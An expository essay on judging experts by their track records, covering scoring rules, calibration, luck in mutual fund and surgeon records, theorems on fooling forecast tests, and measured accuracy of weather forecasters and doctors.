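Expected score = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

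She can't change the second term, which depends only on how uncertain the weather is. The first term is zero if she announces exactly what she believes and positive otherwise. If she believes the chance of rain is 30%, she expects to score 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying it certainly won't rain.

Many natural ways of scoring lack this property. Suppose we used the plain gap between the probability and the outcome, without squaring it. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% would expect an average penalty of 0.42 if she said 30%, but only 0.30 if she said 0%, so she would do best by pretending to be certain that the event won't happen. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a score "strictly proper" if a forecaster can expect to minimise it only by stating her true belief.

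Other scores besides the Brier score are strictly proper, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however many forecasts they make. One such score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. In the dry town, a man who says 0% every day has a Brier score of 0.05, far better than the 0.25 of a woman who always says 50%. But his logarithmic score becomes infinitely bad on the first rainy day, while hers stays at 0.69. Which score to use depends on how harmful it is to be told that something is impossible when it isn't.

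### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that it rains on about 30% of the days when she says 30%. She discriminates well if she can tell days when rain is likely from days when it isn't. These are different abilities, and the Brier score combines them. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how to split an average score into parts:

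Score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the forecast chance of rain and how often it then rains. Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often it rains after each kind of forecast and the base rate. Uncertainty is 0.0475 for every forecaster in the dry town. The table adds Omar, who picks out the same eight days as Ines but says 90% on them instead of 50%.

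| Forecaster | Days right | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0% | 95 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0500 | −0.05 |
| Always says 5% | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Omar | 95 | 0.0128 | 0.0176 | 0.0427 | 0.10 |
| Ines | 95 | 0 | 0.0176 | 0.0299 | 0.37 |

Omar knows as much about the weather as Ines does, but he is overconfident. Real forecasters have been overconfident too. In 85 rain forecasts reported by Brier, it rained only half the time when the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more. It rained 7% of the time when they had put it below 20%, so they could tell to some extent when rain was more likely.

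A layperson who has Omar's record can correct his forecasts by reading "90%" as "50%". She can't improve the forecasts of someone who says 5% every day, even though they are perfectly calibrated. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of expertise, and mathematicians have proved that people who know nothing can fake it. Discrimination is much closer to what we mean by knowing a subject.

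Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against comparing Brier scores from different groups of cases. In one of his simulations, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the forecaster knows each one exactly. She typically scores about 0.167, more than three times as bad as saying 5% every day in the dry town, because her questions are harder. A skill score corrects for only part of this difference. Hoessly points out that if every patient in a clinic has almost the same risk, even perfect risk predictions will score about the same as predicting the base rate for everyone. So an expert with a skill score near zero may lack knowledge, or the cases may have differed too little for anyone to do much better than the base rate.

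### How many answers are enough?

Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right, because 56 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers contain eight or more right ones. If 20 people guess this way, we should expect about one of them to do this well.

Telling a good expert from a mediocre one takes many more answers. Suppose a typical doctor answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and a patient wants to know whether hers is right 70% of the time. She accepts a 5% chance of mistaking a 60% doctor for a better one, and she wants an 80% chance of recognising a 70% doctor. The doctor must get at least 94 answers right out of about 140, which is more questions than most patients ask a doctor in a lifetime.

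This assumes that she already knows the 60% figure. If she is comparing two doctors on separate sets of questions and doesn't know how reliable either is, she needs about 280 answers from each. With only ten answers from each, a doctor who is right 70% of the time will score higher than one who is right 60% of the time in about 60% of comparisons, and lower in about 24%. A patient who must choose today should still prefer the doctor with the higher score, who is more likely than not to be the better one, but she shouldn't be very confident in that choice.

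Skill is harder to tell from luck when the outcome is rare. *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice* describes Pennsylvania's public report cards on heart surgeons, which score only those who have done at least 30 bypass operations in the period. A surgeon who loses 2% of patients has a 55% chance of losing none in 30 operations, and one who loses 4% has a 29% chance. A spotless record over 30 operations therefore does little to distinguish the two.

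Strict statistical tests rarely flag surgeons who were merely unlucky, but they miss surgeons who really are worse. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* reports that when British heart surgeons' results first became public, a surgeon met the professional society's standard if his results were within the 99.99% confidence intervals of the national average. If the average death rate were 2%, a surgeon with 200 operations could lose ten patients instead of the expected four and still meet the standard. A patient could conclude from the published list only that her surgeon was not dramatically worse than average.

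### The letter with ten correct predictions

These calculations assume that the layperson sees a fair sample of the expert's answers. Suppose that a swindler writes to 1,024 people about a share price, telling half that it will rise next week and half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct prediction, and again tells half that the price will rise and half that it will fall. After ten weeks and 2,046 letters, one person has seen him make ten correct predictions in a row, and he offers to sell her an eleventh.

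If he had written only to her, she would be right to be impressed, since a guesser would get all ten predictions right once in 1,024 attempts. But his scheme guarantees that somebody will receive ten correct letters, so the letters she received are no evidence that he knows anything about shares. She can't tell from them which situation she is in, and would have to find out what he told other people.

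The same thing can happen when nobody is cheating. If thousands of people pick shares for a living, some will do very well by luck, and those are the ones whose advertisements we see. In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) studied 2,076 American share funds from 1975 to 2006 to find out how many successful managers were merely lucky. They estimated each fund's alpha, the part of its return, after costs, that four general market factors do not explain. They applied a lenient test that a fund with a true alpha of zero would pass by luck one time in ten, and 170 funds (8.2%) passed.

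To work out how many of the 170 were lucky, Barras and colleagues used the funds' p-values to estimate how many funds really had zero alpha. A p-value is the probability that a fund with zero alpha would get a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The p-values of zero-alpha funds should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of truly good or bad funds should mostly be close to 0. The number of large p-values can therefore be used to estimate roughly how many zero-alpha funds there are. The estimate was 75.4% of all funds, with another 24.0% having negative alpha. About a tenth of the zero-alpha funds should pass the test by luck, which they calculate as 7.6% of all funds. Subtracting these from the 170 leaves 0.6% of all funds, about a dozen, with real skill, and that estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

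"Skill" is a demanding standard here, because even a manager with zero alpha picks shares well enough to cover the fund's costs. Before fees and other expenses, 9.6% of the funds had positive alpha. Some managers apparently know something about shares, but their investors get little of the benefit.

Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, argue that the method finds too few skilled funds. Returns are so noisy that many good funds have large p-values, so the method counts them as having zero alpha. In their simulations, this happened to 65% of funds whose true alpha was 2% or −2% a year, and even two hundred years of data might not be enough for accurate estimates. They also argue that the results are hard to reconcile with expenses, which average about 1% a year. If 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least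 75% should have positive alpha before them, but the estimate was about 10%. In a 2020 reply, *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*, Barras and colleagues argue that other reasonable assumptions make the bias much smaller, and that the method performs far better with data up to 2018.

The critics seem right that 0.6% is too precise a figure to take at face value, but this matters less to an investor looking at the 170 successful funds. If only half of all funds had zero alpha, about 104 of the 170 would still be lucky, and passing the test would not show her which. She can improve her chances by setting a stricter test. Each year, Barras and colleagues formed a portfolio of funds with extremely good records, requiring even better records when luck seemed more common, and it earned an alpha of 1.45% a year. She can also look at more than the record. *Mutual funds conditional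 performance free of data snooping bias* presents a later method that also uses the funds' characteristics, and in simulations this method detected more of the truly skilled funds.

### Forecasts that can't fail, and failures that disappear

An expert can also build a good record out of vague statements like "it will be a difficult year". If such statements come true 98% of the time when an expert makes them and 95% of the time when anyone else does, ten successes in a row multiply the odds that the speaker is an expert by only about 1.4. In the case of the stranger who offered medical advice, getting eight out of ten ordinary yes-or-no questions right multiplied those odds by 6.9. Words like "could" are worse still, because someone who uses them may mean 5% or 95% and can decide afterwards which it was.

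Records that experts keep themselves can mislead even if the experts are honest. Suppose a doctor treats 100 patients and 60 recover. Half of the other 40 go elsewhere. He remembers 60 successes and 20 failures, so he tells new patients that his treatment works 75% of the time. The same problem arises with investment funds, because funds that do badly tend to close, and a list of today's funds leaves them out. Barras and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using a database that keeps closed funds, although they dropped funds with fewer than 60 months of returns.

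### The better surgeon with the worse record

Even a complete and honest record can make the worse of two experts look better if the other takes harder cases. Suppose two surgeons have each operated on 400 patients.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among easy cases | 1 of 100 (1%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| Deaths among hard cases | 30 of 300 (10%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| All deaths | 31 of 400 (7.75%) | 21 of 400 (5.25%) |

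Surgeon A has a lower death rate than surgeon B for both easy and hard cases, but a higher death rate overall, because three quarters of A's patients were hard cases and only a quarter of B's were. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A patient who knows whether her case is easy or hard should compare the surgeons' death rates for that kind of case, and would choose A either way.

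If she doesn't know, someone can adjust the totals for her. The two surgeons together lost 1.75% of their easy cases and 11.25% of their hard ones. At those rates, we would expect A to lose 35.5 patients and B to lose 16.5. A actually lost 31, 13% fewer than expected, and B lost 21, 27% more. This is called risk adjustment, and serious reports on surgeons use a more elaborate version. But after British surgeons' results first came out, the *Guardian* obtained and published figures for named surgeons, some as unadjusted death rates, which would have put B ahead of A.

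Adjustment works only for recorded differences. If the hospital didn't record that the patients in A's hard cases were also unusually frail, the adjusted results will still understate A's skill. A forecaster who can skip questions will likewise get a better Brier score by answering only those where the outcome is almost certain. The score rewards her for stating her probabilities honestly, but not for attempting difficult questions. The simplest solution is to compare forecasters on the same questions, but surgeons can't all be compared on the same patients.

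### What report cards did to the choice of patients

When their patients' death rates are published, surgeons may be tempted to improve their records by turning away patients who are likely to die. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for patients' risk, but surgeons can often see that a patient is sicker than the files suggest. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of these report cards.

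*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites that survey and looks for the effect in the records of elderly American patients from 1987 to 1994. Surgeons can choose which patients get a bypass, but not which people have heart attacks. If report cards made surgeons more selective, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania should have become healthier compared with those in other states, while heart attack patients should not have.

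Dranove and colleagues measured how ill patients were by their hospital bills and days in hospital during the previous year. After the report cards, the illness of bypass patients in the two states fell by about 4% to 5% compared with elsewhere, while heart attack patients showed no such fall. More heart attack patients had bypasses, but all of the increase was among the healthier ones. One benefit was that sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. But among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the share who returned with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. They concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

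Most other research is more favourable. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, covers 22 studies of public reporting and deaths, of which 12 found a benefit, seven found no significant effect and two found mixed effects. Only the study by Dranove and colleagues found harm, and its evidence of extra deaths was statistically marginal. However, a simple count may overstate the benefit of report cards, because a study that follows only people who had the operation will find fewer deaths if surgeons turn the sickest patients away, whatever happens to those patients afterwards.

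Later evidence suggests that some doctors do turn risky patients away. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, describe this as the most consistently documented side effect of public reporting. They cite a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, whose death would not appear in the public figures. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, review similar findings about doctors who open blocked heart arteries with stents. In American states with public reporting, heart attack patients were less likely to get this treatment, especially those in shock, who had the most to gain. When New York stopped counting patients in shock, doctors treated more of them and fewer died in hospital.

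English studies have not found that doctors avoid riskier patients once their results are published. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection*, followed 111,431 people with bowel cancer, including those who never had surgery, so they could check whether surgeons had become more selective. The share who had a major operation was 63.3% before surgeons' results became public in 2013 and 63.2% afterwards. Among patients whose deaths would count in the published figures, the predicted risk stayed at 2.7%, but the share who died within 90 days fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, a steeper fall than the earlier trend. Other improvements at the time may have contributed, but deaths after emergency operations, which the published figures leave out, did not fall. Kelham and colleagues report much the same for over 120,000 stent patients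 in London, and suggest that doctors in the National Health Service may feel less pressure to protect their figures than American doctors, who compete for patients.

Public records seem to make doctors avoid difficult cases sometimes but not always, and much seems to depend on which cases are counted. Where surgeons do avoid difficult cases, a low death rate is evidence partly of skill and partly of caution. A patient who is a difficult case may also learn less from it than she hopes about what will happen to her. *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, a study of English heart surgery, cites evidence that patients generally don't use these figures when making decisions.

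### What to ask of a record

Before relying on an expert's record, a layperson should ask at least these questions:

- Did somebody fix the questions, and what would count as a right answer, before the outcomes were known? If not, the expert may have chosen the questions afterwards, or decided afterwards what a vague answer meant.
- Does the record include every answer? She should ask about patients who left, funds that closed and predictions that went to other people.
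- Who decided whether the answers were right? In the English bowel cancer figures, the deaths come from official death records, and surgeons can't enter or edit the data themselves.
- What would someone without the expertise have scored on the same questions? For rain this might be the base rate, and for a surgeon it might be the number of deaths that an average surgeon would have had with the same patients.
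- Are there enough cases? If the outcome is rare, she should count the deaths or the tornadoes as well as the operations or the forecasts.
- How similar are those cases to hers? A cardiologist's excellent results with 70-year-olds who have had heart attacks are only modest evidence about a 30-year-old with an irregular heartbeat, and a smaller record with patients like her may be worth more.

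## Whether someone who knows nothing can pass a test of forecasts

Even when a layperson asks all the right questions about a record, the forecaster may know exactly how she will judge him. Economists and statisticians have studied an extreme version of this problem, in which neither the tester nor the pretender knows anything about the weather, but the pretender has studied the test. On fairly natural assumptions, no test exists that real experts will pass and such pretenders will fail.

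### Calibration as a test

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, seems worth testing because a real expert will rarely fail. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) shows that someone who announces the true probability of rain every day is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather pattern. It is less clear that a test that fails only badly calibrated forecasters will catch someone who knows nothing.

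She would not catch him with a cruder test that only compares his average forecast with the share of rainy days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni 2008) describes how to pass it. The pretender says 50% on the first day. After that, he says 100% if his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% if they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than 0.5, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days.

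A calibration test is harder to beat, because the tester looks separately at the days on which he said 100%, 50% and 0%. Oakes (1985) showed that no fixed rule for turning past weather into forecasts can pass it in every possible world. Suppose it rains whenever the rule gives a chance below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Then it rains on all the days when the pretender says 40% and on none of the days when he says 60%, and every forecast he makes is at least 50 points out. (Oakes's own example is gentler. When the rule gives 30%, for instance, the true chance is 80%.)

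### Calibration by tossing coins

The pretender can escape by choosing his forecasts partly at random. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who does this in the right way will be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days. The simplest known method comes from Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. Suppose the pretender uses only five different forecasts, and after 60 days his record looks like this:

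| Forecast | Times used | Rainy days | Frequency of rain | Error (frequency minus forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 | 10% | +10 |
| 25% | 20 | 7 | 35% | +10 |
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 30% | −20 |
| 75% | 10 | 6 | 60% | −15 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | 90% | −10 |

He chooses his next forecast as follows:

1. If any forecast has an error of exactly zero, he uses that one.
2. If none does, he finds two neighbouring forecasts such that it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. Such a pair must exist, because it can't rain too rarely after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%. Here the pair is 25% and 50%.
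3. He picks one of the two at random, with probabilities in proportion to the size of the *other* one's error. The errors are 10 and 20 points, so he says 25% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3.

If it rains, he will wish he had said 50%, since it has rained too rarely after that forecast. If it stays dry, he will wish he had said 25%. To see how the two risks balance, multiply the old error of the forecast he picks by today's error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. A negative product means that today's error offsets the old one. On average the product is

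- (2/3)(0.10)(0.75) + (1/3)(−0.20)(0.50) ≈ 0.017 if it rains, and
- (2/3)(0.10)(−0.25) + (1/3)(−0.20)(−0.50) ≈ 0.017 if it doesn't.

So the weather makes no difference to him. The small remainder arises because 25% and 50% are different forecasts, and it shrinks as he uses a finer scale. Foster and Hart prove that if he divides the scale into *N* equal steps, in the long run his expected calibration error will be at most 1/(2*N*). That is 12.5 percentage points with these five forecasts and half a point with whole percentages.

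Oakes's trick no longer works, because today's weather can't depend on a random draw that the pretender has not yet made. If he drew his forecast first and the weather could depend on it, he would fail again.

Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the pretender only improves his past record and predicts nothing. They also think it should make us less impressed that well-known election and sports forecasters are well calibrated, though they don't suggest these forecasters use the method on purpose.

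Passing the test without knowing anything need not take long. In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) shows that *N*³ days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/*N*, so a pretender can get the expected error down to 10 percentage points in 1,000 days. Hart also reports that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that the paper took seven years to appear.

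The result is less mysterious given how little calibration requires. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of rain on every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day. The first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

### Stricter tests fail too

The obvious response is to make the test stricter. In their survey *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra consider weather that repeats a pattern of two dry days and two wet ones. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, and also on the odd days and the even days taken separately. But it always rains after two dry days in a row, so a tester who checked those days would catch him. She could add as many checks of this kind as she liked. Unfortunately, as Lehrer showed in *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (2001), a pretender who knows the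 list of checks can pass them all, even if the list includes every check that a computer could carry out. (In that case no computer could carry out his own method.)

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a much more general result about tests that end after a fixed number of days and use only the forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose that someone who announces the true probabilities will pass such a test with probability at least 1 − *ε*, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing about the subject can also pass with probability at least 1 − *ε*, whatever the outcomes turn out to be, using a suitable method of choosing forecasts at random.

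The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather. The forecaster wins if he passes.

1. Suppose Nature chooses the weather by some lottery, and the forecaster knows the lottery but not the result. He can work out the true chance of rain each day and announce it. By assumption, he then passes with probability at least 1 − *ε*.
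2. So for every lottery Nature might use, the forecaster has a reply that wins with probability at least 1 − *ε*.
3. According to the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games with finitely many strategies, it makes no difference in such a game who has to reveal a strategy first, as long as both may randomise. (Sandroni uses a later version by Ky Fan that allows for a continuous range of forecasts.)
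4. So the forecaster has a single random strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − *ε* against everything Nature can do. He can use it without knowing anything about the weather.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Hart points out that this kind of reasoning is usually a fallacy. For example, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children.

A one-day test shows how the step can be valid here. The tester treats a forecast of a 50% or higher chance of rain as a prediction of rain, and any lower forecast as a prediction of no rain. The forecaster passes if the prediction comes true.

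| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 50% or more | Pass | Fail |
| Forecast below 50% | Fail | Pass |

Someone who knows the true chance of rain can favor the likelier outcome in his forecast, so he passes at least half the time. Someone who knows nothing may fail every time if he always makes the same forecast. But if he tosses a coin to choose between forecasting a 40% and a 60% chance of rain, he passes half the time whatever the weather.

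This example also shows a limit of the theorem. If the true chance of rain is 90%, the expert passes 90% of the time and the pretender still only half the time. The pretender matches the expert's *guaranteed* chance of passing, which may be lower than her actual chance. This matters less when the test passes real experts more reliably. If real experts always have at least a 95% chance of passing, so does the pretender. If a tester is initially 20% confident that a forecaster is an expert, and thinks the alternative is a pretender using this method, he should be at most about 21% confident after the forecaster passes.

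Threatening pretenders with a penalty doesn't help. Suppose the tester pays a forecaster $100 for his forecasts and fines him $1,900 if he fails the test. An expert with a 5% chance of failing expects to lose $95 in fines, so he accepts the deal. A pretender can keep his expected fine to about the same amount even in the worst case, so Olszewski and Sandroni argue that he will accept too.

### What the theorem assumes

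Sandroni's theorem depends on several assumptions, and most ways of avoiding its conclusion consist in dropping one of them.

- The tester puts no limit on what the true probabilities might be, and wants someone who announces them to pass in every case.
- She sees only the forecasts made along the way and what then happened, and does not know what the forecaster would have said if things had gone differently.
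- The pretender knows the test and can randomise, and has unlimited computing power.
- She tests one forecaster at a time.

Shmaya proved in 2008 that someone who knows nothing can pass practically any test of forecasts one could define, even if the tester waits for infinitely many outcomes.

Keeping the test secret helps the tester only a little. If she picks a test at random from a list and the pretender knows the odds, he can treat the random choice as a single test and prepare for that. Olszewski and Sandroni show that if he doesn't know the odds, he can't protect himself against every test at once.

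### Asking for the whole theory

The tester could require the forecaster to hand over a complete theory on the first day, giving the chance of rain after every possible history. For 30 days, this means more than a billion forecasts instead of the 30 that a daily forecaster makes. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that a tester with the whole theory can use a test that a pretender can't be sure of passing. Roughly, for each theory she picks a set of weather sequences that is certain to contain the actual one if the theory is true, but to which almost every other theory gives no chance. The forecaster fails if the actual weather falls outside the set.

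Their proof needed a disputed assumption about infinite sets, the continuum hypothesis, which makes the test hard to use even in theory. For example, if a forecaster gave every day a 50% chance of rain, and it then stayed dry on exactly every third day, nobody could work out whether he had failed the test. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) gives an explicit test without this problem.

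However, such tests guarantee only that every random strategy fails on some sequences. The pretender can still draw up any finite list of ways the weather might work and choose a strategy that is very likely to pass if one of them is right. Foster and Vohra add that it may take an extremely long time to catch him. Also, few real experts could supply a complete theory. A cardiologist can say what she expects for this patient, but not what she would forecast for the thousandth patient after every possible set of results for the first 999.

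### Limits on computing and on theories

Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra proposed a different kind of test in 2009, which Foster and Vohra describe in their survey. The tester reads the sequence of outcomes as a large number followed by a list of its possible factors. The forecaster fails if the list is correct and he had not thought it likely. To be sure of passing, a pretender would have to be able to factor large numbers, which seems to take far more work than checking the answer, as with 10,403. The test is artificial, but it shows that a pretender may need to do much more work than the tester.

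The tester can also rule out some theories in advance. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, show that if the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a bent coin, there is a test that pretenders can't be sure of passing. But a tester who knows that much may hardly need an expert. If each day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the others, she can estimate that chance herself by counting the rainy days.

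Only some restrictions on the true chances help the tester. Olszewski and Sandroni note that pretenders can still pass if the true chance always lies within some range, such as 30% to 70%, but that their proof breaks down if it always lies outside such a range. Suppose a forecaster claims that he can always give the true chance of rain, and that it is never between 30% and 70%. He then can't say 50%, and if he is right, the outcome he favours should happen on at least 70% of days. The tester could require 60 successes in 100 days, which a real expert would achieve about 99% of the time. A pretender who can't tell wet-looking days from dry-looking ones would pass only about 3% of the time if the two were equally common.

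### Comparing two forecasters

Having two forecasters helps a tester because she can compare their forecasts. Suppose one always gives a 50% chance of rain, while the other says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest. If the second is right, it rains on 90% of the days when the pair say "50% and 90%", so the first is badly calibrated on those days. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's 2008 cross-calibration test uses this kind of comparison. Kavaler and Smorodinsky report in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass the test, whatever the others do, while a pretender tested alongside her can pass only in a "small" set of possible worlds.

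Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's 2008 test compares the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the actual outcomes. Suppose that each day the first forecaster gives an outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.5. The ratio of evidence for the first over the second is multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 on each day the outcome happens and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 on each day it doesn't. If it happens on nine days out of ten, the ten days together were about 40 times as probable on the first forecaster's forecasts as on the second's. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, either the test will identify that forecaster or the other's forecasts must have been close to the truth, in which case the tester loses little by choosing the wrong one.

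This seems to me the most useful solution, partly because it fits the case of the patient with two cardiologists. But if neither forecaster knows the truth, the test may still declare one of them informed. They also must not hear each other's forecasts before making their own. Hart mentions a method that lets a forecaster who hears a rival's forecasts beat the rival's Brier score by the amount of the rival's miscalibration. He needs no knowledge of the weather, because he is only correcting the rival's numbers, as a layperson could correct the overconfident Omar's.

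Timing matters even more if the experts recommend actions. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, considers a government that makes decisions and an opposition that says what it would have done. The public sees only the results of what the government did. If both sides choose at the same time, there is a way of scoring them that will eventually identify the better informed, but in general there is none if one side chooses after hearing the other. When there are only two options, any scoring that identifies the better-informed side can also lead the government to choose so badly that the public gets no more than half the benefit of the best decisions, which is as much as tossing a coin would guarantee.

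### Scores that tempt experts to lie

Measures of calibration can also give a real expert a reason to misreport what she knows. Suppose a doctor knows the exact risk of each of 1,000 patients, and the risks are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The usual measure averages the gap between each forecast and how often the event happened among patients given that forecast. If she reports the risks truthfully, she never gives the same forecast twice, so each frequency is 0 or 1 and her average gap is at least 1/3. A colleague who says 50% for everyone will typically have a gap of about one percentage point. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that every earlier measure of calibration could reward a forecaster for stating the same average for everyone.

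They propose a measure that removes this temptation when the forecaster makes all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes. For each cut-off between 0 and 1, they divide the patients into those with forecasts below it and those with forecasts at or above it. In each group, they square the difference between the sum of the forecasts and the number of events. They then add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of patients. The measure is the average of this result over all cut-offs. Its expected value is the sum of two parts. One measures how far the forecasts are from the true risks and is zero for an honest expert, and the other depends only on the true risks.

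Suppose two patients have risks of 20% and 80%. An honest expert expects to score 0.08, and someone who says 40% for both expects 0.09. But someone who says 50% for both also expects 0.08. An expert can no longer gain by lying, but a person who knows only the average risk may do as well as an honest expert.

Forecasters are harder to keep honest when they make forecasts one at a time. Suppose a forecaster correctly says 50% on 100 days, and it rains on 55 of them. If she then says 50% on ten days she knows will be dry, it will have rained on 55 of the 110 days she gave a 50% chance, and she will look perfectly calibrated. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can remove every incentive to lie in this way. They also construct measures under which the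 most she could gain by lying becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. These measures help people who already trust an expert's knowledge but worry about her honesty, though not people trying to identify a forecaster who knows nothing.

### Asking for skill as well as calibration

In practice, a tester can do much better than these theorems suggest if she is willing to fail some real experts. In the dry town where it rains on 5% of days, Ines can pick out the few days on which rain is a real possibility. A pretender who can't tell those days from the others will see rain about 5% of the time after any forecast, so he can be calibrated only by saying about 5% nearly every day. His Brier skill score, which measures improvement over always forecasting the base rate, will be close to zero, while hers is 0.37. A tester who required a score of 0.2 over a long period would pass Ines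 and fail him.

This doesn't contradict Sandroni's theorem, because the tester has given up the guarantee that everyone who knows the true probabilities will pass. Someone who correctly says a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads would show no skill by this measure, and neither would an economist who had discovered that share prices move at random, although that would be worth knowing. Foster and Vohra make a similar point about proper scores, which reward honest forecasts. These scores are good for comparing two forecasters, but a tester can't tell whether a single score is as good as possible unless she already knows how predictable the outcomes are. A patient choosing a doctor can usually accept this limit, because she wants someone whose forecasts will improve on what she could have looked up.

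The tester should choose the baseline carefully. If wet days tend to come in runs, a pretender can beat the base rate by predicting that tomorrow will be like today, so she should compare him with that rule as well. Rare disasters are a harder problem. Foster and Vohra note that fund managers can look skilful for long periods by taking risks that seldom go wrong but are ruinous when they do. If the chance of ruin is 5% a year, about 60% of such managers will avoid ruin for ten years, and their records will show steady profits and no sign of the danger.

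## What measured track records show about experts in different fields

In a handful of fields, researchers have measured how often trained people are right. Weather forecasters do well. Doctors do worse than their training might suggest, and political experts have done badly enough to raise doubts about whether anyone can forecast politics far ahead.

### Weather forecasters

An American weather forecaster estimates the probability of rain every day and soon finds out whether it rained. After a year she has 365 scored forecasts, more than twice the about 140 answers a patient would need to tell a doctor who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time.

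In *Subjective probability forecasting experiments in meteorology*, Murphy and Winkler describe three experiments at four offices of the US National Weather Service. In one, at St. Louis, they examined whether forecasters could tell which places within their area were more likely to get rain. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), they drew on both experiments and everyday forecasting, and concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for rain and for the day's high and low temperatures. The 85 rain forecasts that Brier reported in 1950 were badly overconfident, so forecasters may have learned calibration in the years between, though 85 is a small sample.

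Calibration is easier to achieve than discrimination, since a forecaster who always states the base rate is also calibrated. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* finds the Weather Service's rain forecasts fairly well calibrated and skilful, but somewhat lacking in discrimination. An ideal forecaster would have given middling probabilities such as 30% less often, and 0% or 100% more often.

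In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), weather forecasters' temperature and rain forecasts were highly accurate and agreed closely. They beat the computer model then in use and did about as well as a linear regression, a simple weighted sum of a few measurements. Accuracy differed far more between kinds of forecast than between forecasters. Finding the best forecaster would therefore help a layperson little compared with knowing which kinds of forecast to trust.

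Forecasters now rely much more on computer models, so these old records are better evidence of what people can learn than of how good current forecasts are.

### Doctors and pneumonia

Doctors make many more judgements than most experts, but they seldom write down a probability that anyone could score. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead studied physicians at an outpatient clinic while they were treating patients who might have pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they gave more weight to the symptoms that predicted it better, and they seemed to use the base rate correctly.

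Like the overconfident Omar, the physicians knew which patients were more likely to be ill, but their probability estimates were too high. A patient could correct for this only if she knew how much her own doctor overestimated, which she normally doesn't.

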